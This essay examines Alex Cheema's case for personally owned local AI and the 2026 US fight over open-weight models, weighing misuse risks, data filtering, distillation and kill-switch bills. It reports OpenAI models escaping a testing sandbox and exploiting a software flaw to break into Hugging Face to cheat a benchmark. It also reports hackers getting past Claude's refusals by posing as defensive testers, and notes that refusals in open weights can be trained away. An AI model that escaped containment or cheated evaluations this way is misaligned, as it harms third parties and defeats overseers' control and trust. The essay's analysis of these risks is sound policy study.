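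The study also gives a higher figure, 88.7 percent, which assumes that each question always goes to the local model that will answer it best. The standard for ordinary chat was modest. A local model passed if an AI judge thought its answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model. The best local model passed on 88.9 percent of chat prompts but only 64.9 percent of the main set of reasoning problems. On reasoning problems in architecture and engineering, all the local models together solved only about 41 percent. The tests used single questions with single answers, whereas Cheema wants agents that work for hours. The researchers report similar patterns in a smaller test on longer tasks.

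So 99 percent is still a guess, but a machine that costs about $4,000 can already handle a large share of everyday questions. That doesn't make local AI cheaper than the cloud, because the cloud can run small models too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sends easy questions to small models on Macs and hard ones to a large model in a data center. When the system sent 80 percent of the questions to the right place, it cost 59 percent less than using the large model for everything. Most of the saving came from using smaller models. The Macs were less efficient than data-center chips running the same models, even without batching.

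For harder work, the answer depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models on December 3 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private.

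The gap of a few months applies to the best open models, which few households could run. Someone with one or two Sparks has to use a smaller model and is further behind. Part of the difference also comes from the software around the model. In Latent Space's *Ahmad Osman on why local AI is catching up*, Osman described a friend whose local model couldn't change the lighting on his graphics card, although the hosted version of Claude Code could. The local model succeeded once they gave it access to a search engine.

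The bigger problem for Cheema's 99 percent is that people keep finding new uses for better models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", so open models are always catching up. Around Christmas 2025, Cheema himself tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5. He doubted that it could do much of his company's work, but found that it could do things older models couldn't. The following spring he was still using Opus a lot, and his own cluster was mostly idle. He said local models were becoming good enough for more tasks. But he already had the Macs and could run them for the price of electricity, so he probably wasn't paying Anthropic to save money.

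## How does his case fare in the dispute over releasing weights?

Cheema's users will get better models only if developers keep publishing weights. Governments can influence whether they do, and in the summer of 2026 open weights became the subject of a public fight in Washington.

The Chinese company Moonshot set off the dispute with Kimi K3, a model that rattled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports soon followed that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On July 24, four days after those reports, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). In September,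 the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) went further and backed calls for the United States to develop more open models itself.

### The campaign and the letter

Cheema had already taken a side at the end of the summer panel, when he told people who weren't technical that they could still help by visiting the website of Right to Intelligence, which he said had just come out. In Khalil and colleagues' transcript, he describes it as a way to "advocate for open source" and to keep "freedom of intelligence". He spoke about it for only a few seconds and didn't say who was behind the campaign or what laws it wanted. His remarks show that he wants political protection for open models, but not which rules he would accept.

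Cheema's company seems to have signed the letter too. The letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by August 3, including NVIDIA and "EXO", presumably EXO Labs. Much of it resembles what Cheema says in his talks. Besides making the point about competition, the signatories argue that open weights keep customers from getting locked in to one provider. They also warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which is close to Cheema's worry about businesses losing a model overnight.

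But the letter is about organizations and the country. It describes benefits to start-ups, hospitals, farms and American leadership, and it comes closest to the exocortex in a line about organizations losing "the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". It does not make Cheema's argument that a person should own AI because it is an extension of that person. His co-panelist Osman comes closer in his manifesto, *Opensource AI Must Win*, which calls the ability to run AI "without asking permission" a matter of "existential importance".

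The difference affects how much risk each argument can justify. If open weights are good because they lower prices and help farms, a government can weigh those benefits against the harm a particular model might do, and sometimes the harm will be greater. If people have a right to their own intelligence, as Cheema argues, the government needs a much stronger reason to interfere. His claim needs more support because it would restrict governments more.

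The signatories also have interests of their own. AI News (2026) pointed out that IBM and Dell, like NVIDIA, sell more when more models are available, whoever made them. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which run two of the three services that locked out Cheema's friend, signed later. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, complains that the industry's rival letters on openness and safety point toward the same future. This is awkward for Cheema because several of the companies whose power he set out to reduce are now on his side.

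### What a developer can't take back

Cheema likes local AI because no provider can refuse a request, watch the user or withdraw the model. A developer trying to prevent misuse relies on the same powers. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds and closes suspicious accounts, and can change or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, users can train the refusals away at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and nobody can see what they do with the model afterwards. If researchers find a year later that the model can help someone make a virus, the developer can't get the copies back.

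Amodei has made this argument for years, and Axios' *Big tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) summarizes it as a worry that nobody can revoke or update weights after they are released. The open letter's signatories agree with him about the facts. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Testing before release doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can make a model more capable without changing its weights, by finding better prompts and giving it better tools. Cheema's own field has many examples, such as the local model that managed a task only after its owner connected it to a search engine. A criminal can therefore run a model with better software than the developer had when testing it.

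The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed the same drawbacks of open weights but also said that open weights benefit research and people with few resources. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are much less effective on a model that anyone can retrain at home.

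A provider that keeps a model's weights can sometimes detect misuse and cut off access, as Anthropic did in 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic described how hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations. The hackers got around the model's refusals by pretending to do defensive testing, and they broke into a few of their targets, but Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had used an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider could have noticed.

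Closed models have caused trouble too. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed-off testing environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to cheat on a benchmark. This supports the signatories' point that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. But publishing the weights wouldn't necessarily be safer, because OpenAI could at least switch off its own models, while nobody could switch off thousands of downloaded copies.

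### How much does one more open model add?

Supporters of open weights reply that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, a new open model adds little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and found that most research on misuse hadn't measured marginal risk.

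OpenAI tried to measure the risk of releasing weights in August 2025, before it released GPT-OSS-120B. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" level of risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. On that evidence, OpenAI's decision to release the weights was reasonable.

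If the test allows each model to be slightly more dangerous than the last open one, though, a long series of acceptable releases can end at a level of danger nobody would have accepted at the start. The comparison with closed models can also mislead, because a closed model may have the knowledge to do something terrible and still refuse, or its provider may catch the person asking. An open model with the same knowledge then adds a good deal of risk, even though it adds no new capability.

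The lag between open and closed models helps here. If the best open models are a few months behind, defenders have those months to prepare for what closed models can already do. In computer security that can be enough time to find and fix many flaws, though plenty of people are slow to install the fixes. A four-month lag may not help much in biology. In a post for Anthropic three days after the open letter, Amodei wrote that models might quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defense would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

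The signatories answer that defenders need strong models too, since attackers will have them. This is a good argument for cybersecurity, and Cheema's locked-out friend is the kind of person it is meant to help. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* counts authorized security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. It treats Anthropic's worries about hacking as credible but says that restrictions may favor large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Instead of releasing weights, a lab could check the credentials of professional testers and give them a less restricted model. That would have solved the friend's immediate problem, though the friend would have had to ask permission. AI News noted that the letter offers no figures on incidents or discovered flaws to show that openness has made AI more secure so far.

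Supporters also point out that outsiders can examine open weights. On another panel at the same conference, AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026), Lucas Atkins of the open-model company Arcee AI said people wrongly treat trust and safety as the same thing. He called open models "inherently trustworthy" because anyone can view their files and the code that runs them. He also said many businesses turned to Chinese open models after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable, because they could count on keeping access to those models.

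Cheema is right about access, but he overstates what people can learn by inspecting the weights. The files contain billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and list what the model will do. Outside researchers can run experiments that a closed lab wouldn't allow, and what they learn leads to better safeguards on later models. But finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies already in circulation. Their owners can ignore the fix, and some will have downloaded the model because of the flaw.

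### Leaving the dangerous parts out

A developer could avoid some of this by leaving the dangerous material out of the model's training data. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to reveal it, so further training can undo that. If the model never trained on the material, an attacker has to supply it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on that kind of text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times better than earlier safeguards. The filtering took little compute and didn't make the models noticeably worse at unrelated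 tasks.

This is encouraging for people who want weights released without giving everyone access to bioweapons. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and the agents Cheema has in mind could get such information by searching the web or reading documents their owner gives them. GLM-5.1, the model in his demonstration, also has about a hundred times as many weights as the models in the study, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what it was never taught.

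Making a biological weapon takes specialized knowledge that a filter can find and remove. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for writing code. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biology, where Amodei thinks defense will be hardest, than for computer security. Cheema could accept filtered models without giving up much, since dictation, email and shopping don't require virology.

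### Learning from closed models

On the panel, Cheema recommended using closed models to "bootstrap" systems that run on open ones. He added that many open models had been built this way and that it was proving "quite hard" to stop. He didn't use the word "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs, but that is the kind of bootstrapping the labs object to. Bootstrapping can also mean asking a closed model to plan a project or write its code.

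A lot of distillation is harmless. Joseph Nelson, who runs the computer-vision company Roboflow, told the same panel about a marine research institute with a large collection of deep-sea video. The institute uses big general models to label the footage, then trains a small model on the labels. This model can run on a submarine and only needs to recognize sea life.

The labs object to rivals who collect a closed model's answers on a huge scale to build a competitor. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a company that can copy much of the result can spend less. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that Amodei called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the White House had accused China of stealing from American companies on a large scale,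 and the US government had accused Moonshot of theft. The signatories of the open letter defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying.

Another objection concerns safety. A developer can copy a closed model's skills without the safeguards that the original lab may have spent months building, and then release the copy to everyone.

Distillation both helps and weakens Cheema's case. If it is hard to stop, the closed labs can't keep their lead for long, which is what he wants. But then some of the progress of open models comes from the labs he wants people to stop depending on. A user who downloads such a model no longer needs Anthropic's permission to run it, but the next version may be worse if Anthropic gets better at protecting its outputs or stops selling its best model to the public. Nobody outside the companies knows how much worse.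 Nelson's institute could keep its submarine model either way, because its narrow job stays the same, but a business trying to stay near the frontier is in a weaker position.

### What Washington might require

Amodei says he has never advocated a ban on open weights. In his Anthropic post, he asked for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with the crackdown on distillation and limits on authoritarian countries' access to powerful chips. Those measures would still reduce the supply of open models that Cheema depends on, because the Chinese companies behind many of the best ones would find it harder to train new models, and some models might fail the tests.

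The same tests would also affect open and closed models differently, because a model could reasonably pass if it were offered as a service but fail if its weights were released. Someone testing a closed model can count its refusals and the provider's monitoring as safeguards, but someone testing an open model has to assume that an attacker will remove the refusals and run it where the provider can't monitor it.

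Congress is considering several versions of this idea. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) covers a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. It also covers the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". A developer can't do that to weights other people have downloaded. Unless the act exempted downloaded copies, it would in effect forbid the release of any open model powerful enough to be covered.

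The administration is divided. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The US government can't order Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, but it could keep American businesses away from their models. Those businesses are the customers Cheema now talks about most.

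### What Cheema has said about misuse

Cheema has said much more about how safety rules burden users than about why the rules exist. He has complained about his friend's lockout and about businesses losing models overnight, and his 2024 primer with Baioumy treated resistance to regulation as an advantage. AI Engineer's profile lists large downloads, expensive memory, awkward networking and software that is too hard to use as the obstacles he sees to local AI, and the list does not include misuse.

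On the panel, Cheema didn't say whether there is any model he would rather its developer kept private, such as one that could help someone start a pandemic, though he may have addressed the question on X or in an interview. He could use the marginal-risk argument, or he could accept filtering and tests for the few most dangerous abilities while defending open weights for everything else. Accepting those limits would fit the practical part of his case fairly well, because a business that wants protection from sudden withdrawal doesn't need a model that can explain how to make a virus. It would fit less well with his claim that AI is part of a person's mind, since the government would then be deciding what that part may know.
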